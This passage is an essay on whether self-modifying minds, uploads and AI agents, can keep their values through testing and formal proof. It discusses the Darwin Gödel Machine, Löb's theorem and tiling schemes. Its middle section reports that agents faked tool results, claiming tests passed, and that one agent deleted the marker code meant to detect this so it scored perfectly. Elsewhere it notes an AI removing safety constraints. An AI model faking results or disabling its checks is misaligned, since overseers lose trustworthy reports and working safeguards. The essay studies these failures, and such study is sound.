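GOLEM begins with goals that its tests can refer to, but an upload has no file listing what she cares about. Her unedited copies would have to recognise whether the edited one still cared about the same things, and they might disagree about which changes to allow. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, allows goals to change within limits because he thinks an open-ended mind has to balance preserving its identity against growing into forms its earlier versions could not comprehend. An upload who hopes to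 learn to love opera would want some of that growth, so her tests couldn't reject every copy whose tastes differ from hers.

### How many edits testing makes affordable

If each edit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining her, an upload can make only ten before her chance of survival falls below about 99 percent. Tests improve these odds. Let h be the chance that an edit she tries is harmful, and d the chance that her tests catch a harmful edit so that she can reverse it. If the failures are independent, then over n trials:

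- chance that no harmful edit gets through = (1 − h(1 − d))ⁿ ≈ e^(−nh(1 − d))

If h is 1 in 1,000 and d is 99.9 percent, one in a million tried edits does undetected harm. She can try about 10,000 edits and still have a 99 percent chance that none does undetected harm. After a million, that chance is 37 percent. After a billion, she should expect about a thousand undetected harmful edits. Even very good tests therefore wouldn't be enough for Fallenstein's emulated Steinhardt to complete his series safely.

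The result depends heavily on how many of the edits she tries are harmful. The table shows the number of trials that keep the risk to 1 percent if the tests never reject a good edit.

| Harmful share of edits tried | Trials without tests | Trials if tests catch 99% | Trials if tests catch 99.9% | Harmful share of accepted edits, if tests catch 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
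| 1 in 100 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 0 | 10 | 100 | about 1 in 9,000 |
| 9 in 10 | 0 | 1 | 11 | about 1 in 110 |

The last row corresponds to Shulman's guess that most alterations would do damage. In that case, eleven trials would give her about one edit worth keeping. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since a copy who can no longer speak will fail any test, and her tests might catch far more than 99.9 percent of such obvious damage. The most important figures are how often an edit does subtle harm and how often her tests catch it.

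She could measure the detection rate by planting harmful edits in some copies and asking reviewers to find them without knowing which copies had been altered. If the reviewers caught all of 3,000 planted edits, she could be fairly sure that they miss fewer than one in 1,000. If another 3,000 ordinary edits included no harmful ones, she could be similarly sure that h is below 1 in 1,000. Together, these results would suggest that fewer than one edit in a million is harmful and gets past the reviewers. Without the planted edits, she would need about three million harmless edits to show this. But she can plant only the kinds of harm she knows how to produce, and her reviewers could be much worse at noticing other kinds.

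The measurement also requires 3,000 damaged versions of the upload. Shulman says that such experiments are feasible only if the experimenters can delete the failures and reuse the computing power. He expects this to suit what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Emulations who cared about their own survival would prefer to escape. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, and slightly fewer accepted or leaned towards the view that she dies. An upload who regards each deleted copy as a death, or who doesn't want to make thousands of people mentally ill, will have much less evidence.

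She could add more reviewers to make up for this, but how much they help depends on how independent their mistakes are. If ten reviewers each miss half of all harmful edits, and their mistakes are independent, all ten will miss only one in 1,024. Ten copies of one person don't make independent mistakes, and if they all share the weakness that lets an edit past the first, the other nine will miss it too. A few friends with different temperaments could catch more harmful edits than a thousand copies.

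### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Researchers have already built AI systems that use tests to decide which changes to themselves to accept. The inspiration was Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, described in 2003, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that most changes cannot in practice be proved beneficial, so they replaced the proof with a test.

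Their system starts with one coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive. That agent analyses the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code, which produces a new agent. The new agent then attempts a set of programming problems. It joins the archive as long as it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

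The researchers ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, a collection of problems from real software projects, the share of problems solved rose from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The improvements made on SWE-bench also helped on Polyglot, where the best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 percent.

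The archive helped too. In a version without it, the system always modified its latest working agent, so one poor change made later improvements harder. With the archive, the system could return to older agents or continue from ones that had temporarily got worse. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors of the second kind. An upload who restored her backup every time a test score fell would miss these improvements. But if she kept going after a bad result, she would have to live as a worse version of herself in the hope that later edits would help.

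The Polyglot scores also show a problem with choosing edits by test. The best agent scored 38 percent on the 50 problems used to evaluate agents during the run, but 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. When someone picks the top scorer from many candidates, part of its score is usually luck. An upload who picked the best of a hundred edited copies should expect it to do worse after the trial.

Zhang and colleagues reported a more serious failure when they used the system on another problem. The language model sometimes made up tool results instead of using the tool. For example, it might report that all the software tests had passed when it had run none. To detect this, the researchers had the program insert markers into the record whenever the model used a tool. If the markers appeared in text the model had written itself, it was imitating tool use. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by partly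 fixing the problem. Another got a perfect score after only two modifications in its lineage, without fixing anything. It had removed the code that inserted the markers, although it had been instructed not to change them, so the check could no longer detect imitated tool use.

Keeping the highest-scoring agent would have meant keeping the one that had disabled the check. The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and found that such tampering was more common when the functions were visible. This should worry an upload, because her edited copy would remember every test she had devised before saving her state. Saving first and letting other people design the tests afterwards would be safer.

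Some other systems can also rewrite the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names Hyperagents, from 2026, and Gödel Agent, which predates the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers two systems that came after the Darwin Gödel Machine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure of a whole clade (an agent and its descendants), and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task. An upload could similarly judge an edit partly by how her copies turn out several edits later, although each trial would take much longer.

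All this is only weak evidence about human values. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, the edits changed only the tools and procedures around the language model, which is more like giving an upload a better forecasting computer than editing her brain. The researchers also measured programming skill, not whether each agent still wanted what its predecessor had wanted. Programmers can usually check whether software works, but no one has a comparable check for whether a mother still loves her children as she used to. And the search counted as a success if it found one good agent among many poor ones, whereas an upload cares about the particular copy who will carry on her life. Zhang and colleagues treat benchmark gains as "necessary but insufficient" evidence of progress, though they found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents.

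### Harm that tests can miss

Tests easily miss rare failures. Suppose an edited copy would do something terrible in one situation out of a thousand. If the copy is tested in 200 randomly chosen situations, there is an 82 percent chance that the tests will reveal nothing wrong. With 3,000 situations, the chance falls to about 5 percent.

Testing in more situations doesn't help if none of them resembles the one that matters. In the 2013 discussion, Fallenstein gave the example of an AI's distant descendant that has whole solar systems of computing hardware and must avoid accidentally running simulations that contain suffering beings. No one can stage that situation in advance, and a less powerful successor never has to face it.

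An upload could reply that she doesn't need to test her distant descendants today. If each edit improves her memory by 5 percent, the next version will face nearly the same life as the last, and she can repeat the tests as her circumstances change. This works as long as new abilities arrive gradually. But asking reviewers for their opinion would not test the first version of her who could talk any reviewer into anything. Staged situations would also become less convincing, because a copy much cleverer than the people staging them might realize that an unlocked safe was a test and leave the money alone for that reason.

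Small drifts can also add up without failing any test. Suppose each edit weakens an upload's concern for her children by 0.5 percent, and her tests detect only changes of 1 percent or more. If she compares each version only with the one before, every edit passes, and after a hundred edits she has lost 39 percent of her original concern. If she compares each version with the original instead, the third edit fails. So she should keep an unedited copy and compare each new version with it.

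The original will become a less useful judge as the edited versions improve. After enough edits, she may no longer understand their reasons. She could veto any edit she doesn't understand, which would keep her safe but end the improvements. Otherwise she has to trust the edited version's own account of why the change was good, as we would expect from the Vingean principle. If she lets recently edited copies judge instead, they will understand more, but they may have inherited a fault that an earlier review missed.

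Even the original can't detect a flaw she has always had. If she has always been too impressed by people who sound calm, she and all her unedited copies may approve of an edit that makes her calmer and less attentive. The tests would then have a detection rate near zero, however many copies took part. Outside reviewers would help, as would questions with answers anyone can check, such as whether the edited copy notices when a contractor has overcharged her.

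A backup can restore an upload's mind but not any savings her edited copy gave away, so she shouldn't let a copy on trial control anything important. But then she won't find out how it handles real responsibility. Restoring a backup also erases everything she has experienced since it was made, which could be ten years of memories if the fault takes that long to appear. By then she may no longer think there is a fault, so someone else has to hold the backup and have the authority to use it against her wishes. Making few edits, with long gaps between them, gives faults more time to appear and makes it easier to tell which edit caused them.

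### Refusing further change

If the tests aren't good enough for the next edit, an upload can simply keep the mind she has, which requires no proof. She could decide in advance to accept a total risk of 1 percent that a harmful edit gets past her tests, and stop when she reaches that limit. If one edit in ten were harmful and her tests caught 99.9 percent of those, she would reach it after trying about a hundred edits.

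Her values could still change through ordinary experience. Shulman notes that people would normally fear this happening to copies that live different lives. The superorganisms he describes avoid it by deleting each copy after a limited time and starting a fresh one from the same saved state. This keeps their values fixed, but no copy lives or learns for long, so the approach would have little appeal for an upload who wants a life of her own.

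Emulations that stop editing themselves could also lose out to those that continue. Shulman imagines a competitive market in which anyone can copy a skilled emulation cheaply. Owners make more copies until wages fall to the cost of running one, and then even a modest advantage in productivity lets one lineage outbid the rest for computing power. If some edits raise both productivity and the risk of insanity or changed values, competition could force most emulations to adopt them. Shulman cites Nick Bostrom's 2004 warning that such competition could eventually produce a population that earlier generations would have considered worthless, without happiness, humour or even conscious experience.

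A small advantage would matter a lot because Shulman expects an economy of emulations to grow very fast, perhaps doubling every few weeks. Suppose an upload's resources double every four weeks, and an edited rival's resources grow at a rate 10 percent higher. If they start equal, the rival will have about 2.5 times as much after a year and about 90 times as much after five years. The upload would by then be richer than when she began, but would have only about 1 percent of their combined resources and correspondingly little influence over what happened next.

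This wouldn't necessarily ruin her. In Shulman's account, only emulations who depend on wages become unable to afford to run, so an upload who owned her hardware could last longer. Laws could also limit risky edits, but a country that enforced them might fall behind one that did not. Shulman suggests that copies restored regularly to a trusted saved state could enforce a worldwide agreement, since they would have no time to drift. He adds that such copies could also maintain a permanent totalitarian state.

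Shulman describes his paper as a very brief sketch, and its forecast depends on cheap copying and fierce competition. If emulations were expensive or rare, an upload who stopped editing herself would lose much less. He proposes selecting and testing the first emulations carefully for good character, because competition might later make it harder to be cautious.

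## Would the obstacle return if an upload used formal proof to check its changes?

Fallenstein claims that ordinary human judgement avoids the Löbian obstacle but isn't reliable enough for a very long series of edits, and that the only known remedy is to write out formal proofs and have a computer check them. But the obstacle applies to agents that act on such proofs. So an upload apparently has to either rely on judgement that makes too many mistakes or use formal proofs and face the obstacle.

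The second half of this dilemma is weaker than it looks, since a mathematician who has a computer check her proof doesn't become a proof-based agent. She accepts the result because she believes, on ordinary, informal grounds, that the axioms are true and the checker works. Whether the obstacle returns for an upload depends on what the upload wants the proof to establish.

### Checking one edit

An emulation constantly has to look up the strengths of connections between simulated neurons. Suppose an upload's present memory routine searches through a long list for each one, and an engineer offers her a faster routine that uses an index. She wants to be sure that the new routine never returns a wrong number, so she asks for a proof in T of this statement:

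- for every table of connections s and every pair of neurons q, old(s, q) = new(s, q)

The proof might be long, but it concerns two short programs, and a computer can check every line. If the proof is valid, she can accept the equation as she would any other theorem of arithmetic. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because she has the proof itself and not just an assurance that one exists.

The proof covers only what is in the equation, which leaves out time, for example. If the emulator waits for every number before it advances simulated time, the upload won't notice the difference. Otherwise, some signals might arrive earlier than before and change what she thinks.

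### Certifying a copy's later edits

Now suppose she wants a copy of herself to choose its own edits. The copy may install an edit only if it finds a proof in T that the edit is safe. Let "safe" mean that the edited program never overwrites her saved original, which engineers could define exactly. By reading the copy's code, she can prove in T:

- for every edit e, if the copy installs e, then □Safe(e)

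The upload wants to conclude Safe(e), but she faces the same gap as in the toy case. T could prove the missing step for every edit e only if it already proved that every edit is safe, including one that starts by erasing the original.

As a person, she can take the missing step without T. She believes T is sound, so she believes whatever the copy installs will be safe. She can formalize this argument in a system one step stronger than T. The obstacle would return only if the copy needed a proof in T for every action and then wanted to start another copy with the same powers.

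She still relies on informal judgement, but she uses it once instead of a billion times. Suppose she is 99.5 percent sure that T is sound, that the checker has no bugs and that the definition of "safe" is right. If she is right, only a hardware error can let a harmful edit through. One error in a million checks would be far too many for a billion edits. But if two computers with that error rate check every proof and fail independently, both will be wrong only once in a trillion checks. The chance of such an error in a billion edits is then about 0.1 percent, and her chance of avoiding harm is about 99.4 percent.

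So a person who uses proofs as a tool can get much of their reliability without facing the obstacle, at least for properties as simple as not overwriting a file. But her later selves would also have to keep believing in T and using the checker, and a proof that an edit has such a property doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Proving that an edit is an improvement

The lookup routine was easy to approve because the proof only had to show that nothing would change. Proving that an edit makes things better can be much harder, as Fallenstein and Soares found when they applied their model to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine.

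Suppose an upload hands her editing decisions to such a program. It will accept an edit only if T proves that the edit is strictly better than waiting, which means keeping a program that acts on proofs in T. If T were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the program might happen to accept the best possible edit tomorrow because of a worthless proof. T can't prove its own consistency, so it can't rule this out. T therefore can't prove that any edit today is strictly better than waiting.

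Anyone who believes that T is consistent can dismiss this possibility in a moment, but the program has no way to use that belief.

### Choosing successors that are easy to verify

Steinhardt thought that MIRI was trying to rescue an argument it should have abandoned. He agreed that an AI can't approve a change merely by reasoning that its modified self will do only what it proves to be safe. He thought the AI has to base its proof on an examination of what the new program does.

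Steinhardt imagined a program that repeatedly chooses an action, updates its model of the world and calculates its utility. If someone proposes a new method for choosing actions, the program should accept it only after verifying that, from some step on, the new method always yields more utility than the old one would have. Steinhardt doubted that any procedure could verify this for every possible method, so he wanted the AI to stick to changes that are easy to reason about.

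One technique he suggested is to divide all the states of the world into finitely many groups. For an upload who wants to protect her saved original, there might be four:

1. The original is intact and no edit is in progress.
2. The original is intact and an edit is under review.
3. The original is intact and the computer is installing an edit.
4. The original is gone.

A computer draws an arrow from one group to another if any state in the first could lead directly to any state in the second. If no chain of arrows leads from group 1 to group 4, the program will never destroy the original. The diagram may include chains that no actual sequence of events could follow, so this method will sometimes reject a safe program. It won't approve an unsafe one, provided no arrows are missing. Steinhardt said such techniques had been extraordinarily successful on fairly complex systems.

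Steinhardt also suggested requiring every proposed modification to come with a proof that it is safe. Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work began with this idea. She pointed out that Steinhardt considered the rule safe because he believed that whatever is provably safe is safe. An AI that builds another AI under the same rule needs the same assumption but can't prove it in its own proof system.

Fallenstein also explained what sort of argument is needed to show that a distant successor is safe when no one can examine it in detail. If each AI builds the next, people have to argue that AI number 1,000,000 will be safe because number 999,999 builds only safe AIs, which is true because number 999,998 builds only safe AIs, and so on. The first AI can't foresee those distant designs either, so it needs the same sort of argument.

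People use such general arguments successfully. *Vingean reflection*, a reference page on reasoning about agents one can't predict, gives the example of Deep Blue's programmers, who knew from the way it searched through possible games that it would try to win. A proof-based agent has difficulty with such arguments and fails to approve successors that are obviously safe. Fallenstein stressed that this difficulty has nothing to do with programs whose safety is undecidable.

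Steinhardt's advice would suit an upload's early edits, which she can keep simple. The diagram becomes less useful once a copy can install its own edits, because an unknown edit could turn the copy into nearly any program, so an arrow leads from group 3 to group 4. She could remove the arrow by having a checker examine every edit before installation, but she would have to make sure no edit altered the checker.

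### A checking layer that never changes

Suppose the upload runs on a computer with a checker that no version of her can modify. The checker accepts an edit only if it comes with a valid proof that the edit is safe, whoever proposes it. Later versions of her don't have to prove that the checker is sound, because she judged it sound before she switched it on. Each edit needs only its own proof.

Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, describes software of this kind. It has a part that can change, a small trusted gate, and a proposer that suggests changes with evidence for them. The proposer can be a person, a search procedure or a language model, and no one has to trust it. Programming languages have let programs modify their own interpreter since the 1980s, but people found the results very hard to reason about. Amin argues this has changed because proof checkers now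 work at a practical scale and language models can write proofs for them.

In her main example, the part that can change is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. A user proposes a new rule for expressions that begin with a number, so that "(2 3 4)" means 2 times 3 times 4. The gate requires a proof that this is a conservative extension, which roughly means that everything that worked before still works the same way. Lean, a widely used proof checker, verifies the proof. With the new rule, "(2 3 4)" gives 24, and "(+ 1 2)" still gives 3. The gate rejects a proposal to double every numerical result, because no such proof exists.

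A conservative extension of a conservative extension is also a conservative extension of the original. So Amin can guarantee that the interpreter will still run old programs correctly after any number of changes, without predicting what the changes will be. The upload wanted this kind of general assurance about her copy's edits. The guarantee depends on Lean being sound. Lean can't prove its own soundness, but people can believe it on other grounds.

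Some of the checking layer can change too. In Amin's design, each gate applies a policy that a user can modify through another gate one level up. An upload might want to replace the rule "never overwrite the original" with "never overwrite the original or the two backups". The higher gate could require a proof that every edit allowed by the new rule would also have passed the old one. She could also install a faster proof checker if she could prove that it accepts exactly the same proofs as the present one, which is the same kind of statement as the equation about the lookup routine.

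The obstacle would return if she wanted the layer to approve stronger axioms on the grounds that they are sound, because T can't prove the soundness of a system at least as strong as itself. She would have to open the layer and make that change on her own judgement. But she might face such a decision only a few times in a very long life, and she could let friends and their copies spend years on each one.

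Researchers discussed a similar idea for AI in late 2024, when Demski asked for collaborators to work on tiling. A commenter asked how important the Löbian obstacle was and suggested assuming a "fixed meta level", a part of the learning algorithm that stays the same while the AI it produces becomes very powerful. This assumption might make it easier to prove that the AI will have desirable properties. Demski replied that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach. He thought probabilistic results could be strong enough and looked less suspicious, and he preferred proving that a whole system has certain safety properties to proving that every action is safe.

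But he was also less optimistic than the commenter about fixing one level and leaving the rest unknown. If no one understands the algorithm, no one can rule out that it contains inner agents with their own opinions about self-improvement. The commenter replied that good guarantees about the whole system should also show that any such agents were too well contained to act on those opinions. However, the commenter doubted that people would learn to set up such a system within two decades.

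An upload on a fixed layer is much like the system that worried Demski. No one understands the algorithm that her neurons carry out, and she has opinions about self-improvement. The layer checks her edits but not what she learns from experience, which can change her a great deal. She might also pay an engineer to run a copy of her on another computer without the layer.

In his call for collaborators, Demski wrote that designers are effectively in a fight with an AI that would remove its safety constraints if it got the chance. They should therefore want constraints that the AI would keep, even if they never intend to let it modify itself. An upload who came to see the layer as a pointless restriction would be in a similar fight with her earlier self, and she would have years of accelerated thought to find a way round the layer.

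### Repairs that let the checker change too

MIRI's researchers wanted agents that could build successors with their own proof checkers. The simplest scheme, in which an agent using T₇ builds one using T₆, allows this but runs out after seven steps. An endless series of systems would avoid that limit, and the 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describes one, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each system proves that the next is sound. In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, a note from December 2013, Fallenstein explains that these systems are consistent but not sound.

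Armstrong and Fallenstein showed that every endless series of this kind has the same fault. The idea is similar to the procrastination paradox. Suppose each agent in a line wants someone to press a button at least once. Agent n uses system Tₙ, and hands over to agent n + 1 if Tₙ proves that the button will still get pressed afterward. Otherwise, agent n presses the button.

1. Tₙ proves that agent n + 1 will either press the button or find a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that the button will get pressed later.
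2. Tₙ also proves that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true.
3. So Tₙ proves that the button will get pressed either way, and agent n hands over.
4. The same is true for every n, so no agent ever presses the button.

The button never actually gets pressed, so every system in the series has proved something false. The systems can do this without contradiction because their axioms don't rule out extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary whole numbers, and so allow the button to be pressed after that many steps.

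Fallenstein's note, which describes joint work with Christiano, constructs an endless series of sound systems. Each system Tₙ proves only that the next, Tₙ₊₁, is right about statements of the form "at every time, such-and-such holds", where a computer could check any single time. This covers "The copy never overwrites the original" but not "The copy will eventually make a backup", so the argument about the button fails at step 2. An agent can use Tₙ to approve a successor that uses Tₙ₊₁, and each successor can do the same.

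This covers more than simple prohibitions. Fallenstein and Soares show that it can also cover comparisons between whole futures if later benefits count for less. Suppose an upload rates each year of her life between 0 and 1, and each year counts half as much as the one before. Everything after the first ten years is then worth at most about 0.002 in total, compared with a maximum of 2 for her whole life. The claim "my life with this edit will be at least as good as without it" becomes:

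- however far ahead one calculates each life, the value so far of life with the edit, plus the most that it could still gain, is at least the value so far of life without it.

A computer can check each case of this if it can calculate how her world will develop. But the method doesn't work for someone who wants a backup to exist eventually and doesn't care when, because that goal doesn't give later years less weight.

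An upload can strengthen this repair only so far. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, start from the theorem that no program can list an endless series of sufficiently strong 2-consistent systems in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next. Roughly, a system is 2-consistent if it never wrongly proves a statement such as "from some day on, the copy is never cruel again". Steinhardt's condition, that the new method does better at every step after some point, is also a statement of this kind. So an upload can't have an endless, computable series of sound systems in which each proves that the next is reliable about all such statements. Łełyk and Walsh ask what happens if the series doesn't have to be computable, but an upload could hardly use such a series.

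The 2013 paper also offers a different scheme, called parametric polymorphism, in which every agent uses the same system. The system includes a symbol κ that stands for some whole number, but it doesn't specify which. In outline, its extra axioms state:

- if κ > 0 and this system proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true

Let φ(κ) mean that the next κ edits are safe. Suppose a copy approves an edit only if the system proves φ(κ), counting that edit as the first. Then any edit the copy approves starts a run of κ − 1 safe edits. If the upload has checked that installing the copy is also a safe edit, that makes κ safe edits in all. She can therefore approve the copy by the same standard the copy will use, and every later version can approve its successor in the same way.

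Löb's theorem doesn't make the system inconsistent, because κ falls by one each time the axiom applies. One can check from outside the system that everything it proves is true, whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the extra axioms are trivially true. If everything the system proves is true when κ is 6, the axioms are true when κ is 7, so everything it proves is true then too. The same step works from each number to the next.

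The upload can't prove within her system that all later edits are safe. She can prove that the next κ edits are safe, but not that κ is at least 1, because the system's theorems have to be true even when κ is 0. She can reason outside the system, see that the theorem holds for every κ and conclude that the edits will be safe forever, but a purely proof-based agent could not. She also can't fully rely on her copy's proofs. If the copy reports that it has proved a theorem about prime numbers, she can derive from the axioms only that the theorem is true if κ is greater than 0.

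In a later variant, called model polymorphism, κ picks out a mathematical universe in which statements are true or false, instead of standing for a number. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) include reviews of a 2015 paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar that applied the idea in HOL, proof-checking software for higher-order logic. The scheme assumes that there is an endless series of large cardinals, infinite sets so big that ZFC can't prove they exist, so anyone who relies on it has to trust more mathematics.

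| Scheme | What an agent can prove about its successor's conclusions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stepping down from T₇ | All of them are true | It runs out after seven steps |
| The endless series of 2013 | All of them are true | Every system in the series proves something false |
| Fallenstein's sound series | Those about what holds at every time are true | It doesn't cover what must happen eventually |
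| Parametric polymorphism | They hold with κ reduced by one | It never proves that any particular number of edits is safe |

*Vingean Reflection*, a summary of open problems from a MIRI workshop, calls the existing solutions "by no means satisfactory". They handle the standard examples, the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, which makes their flaws harder to see. Fallenstein and Soares's 2015 report, which MIRI announced under a similar title, reviews the proof-based work only as a source of ideas for more realistic designs.

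An upload needs these repairs less than a proof-based AI does. She can use a fixed checker and her own belief that it is sound, and she can reason outside any of these systems when it can't prove what she wants. But all of this helps only if she can state what she wants proved.

### What would the proof be about?

Fallenstein and Soares assume that their agent has a definition of expected utility in the language of set theory. The agent never has to calculate a utility, but without the definition it has no statement to prove. No one has written such a definition of what a person cares about, so an upload who wants to go on loving her children can't formally state, let alone prove, that an edit would preserve that love.

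She can avoid the problem for edits that are supposed to change nothing, like the faster lookup routine. She can also protect things that engineers know how to define, such as her backups or the lock on her editing tools. But the edits she finds most interesting would change how she thinks, so she can't prove that they change nothing. She could prove that her backups are safe without knowing whether she would still want to use them after an edit.

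In his call for collaborators, Demski says that when researchers model an AI that learns a person's values, they usually assume the person already knows them. He hoped to develop a theory in which an AI could align itself with people who are uncertain about their own values. An upload who doesn't yet know whether she would enjoy opera would need a similar theory for her successors.

Unlike the designers of an AI, she has a saved original that is itself a program, so "the original would approve of this edit after studying it for a month" is an exact mathematical statement, even though it doesn't mention love or children. She could use it as her definition of a good edit, which would at least give the checker something to check. The definition would include all her faults, such as being too easily persuaded by calm people, and a clever successor might design edits to exploit them.

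The easiest way to establish such a statement for any single edit is to run the original for a month and see what it decides. This repeats the review by unedited copies, and writing the result as a proof adds nothing. A general proof about all the edits her successors might propose would be more useful, but it would have to show how a whole human brain would respond to arguments no one has thought of yet.

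Existing proofs about neural networks fall far short of this. Researchers typically prove that an image classifier will give the same label if each pixel changes by no more than a small amount. One common method starts with a range of possible values for each pixel, then calculates the range for every artificial neuron, layer by layer. The ranges usually become too wide, much as Steinhardt's diagrams can contain extra arrows, so the proof may fail even if those pixel changes would never alter the label. Through 2025, the networks in such proofs were far smaller than the leading language models, let alone a human brain. The researchers also had the advantage of knowing exactly what they wanted to prove.
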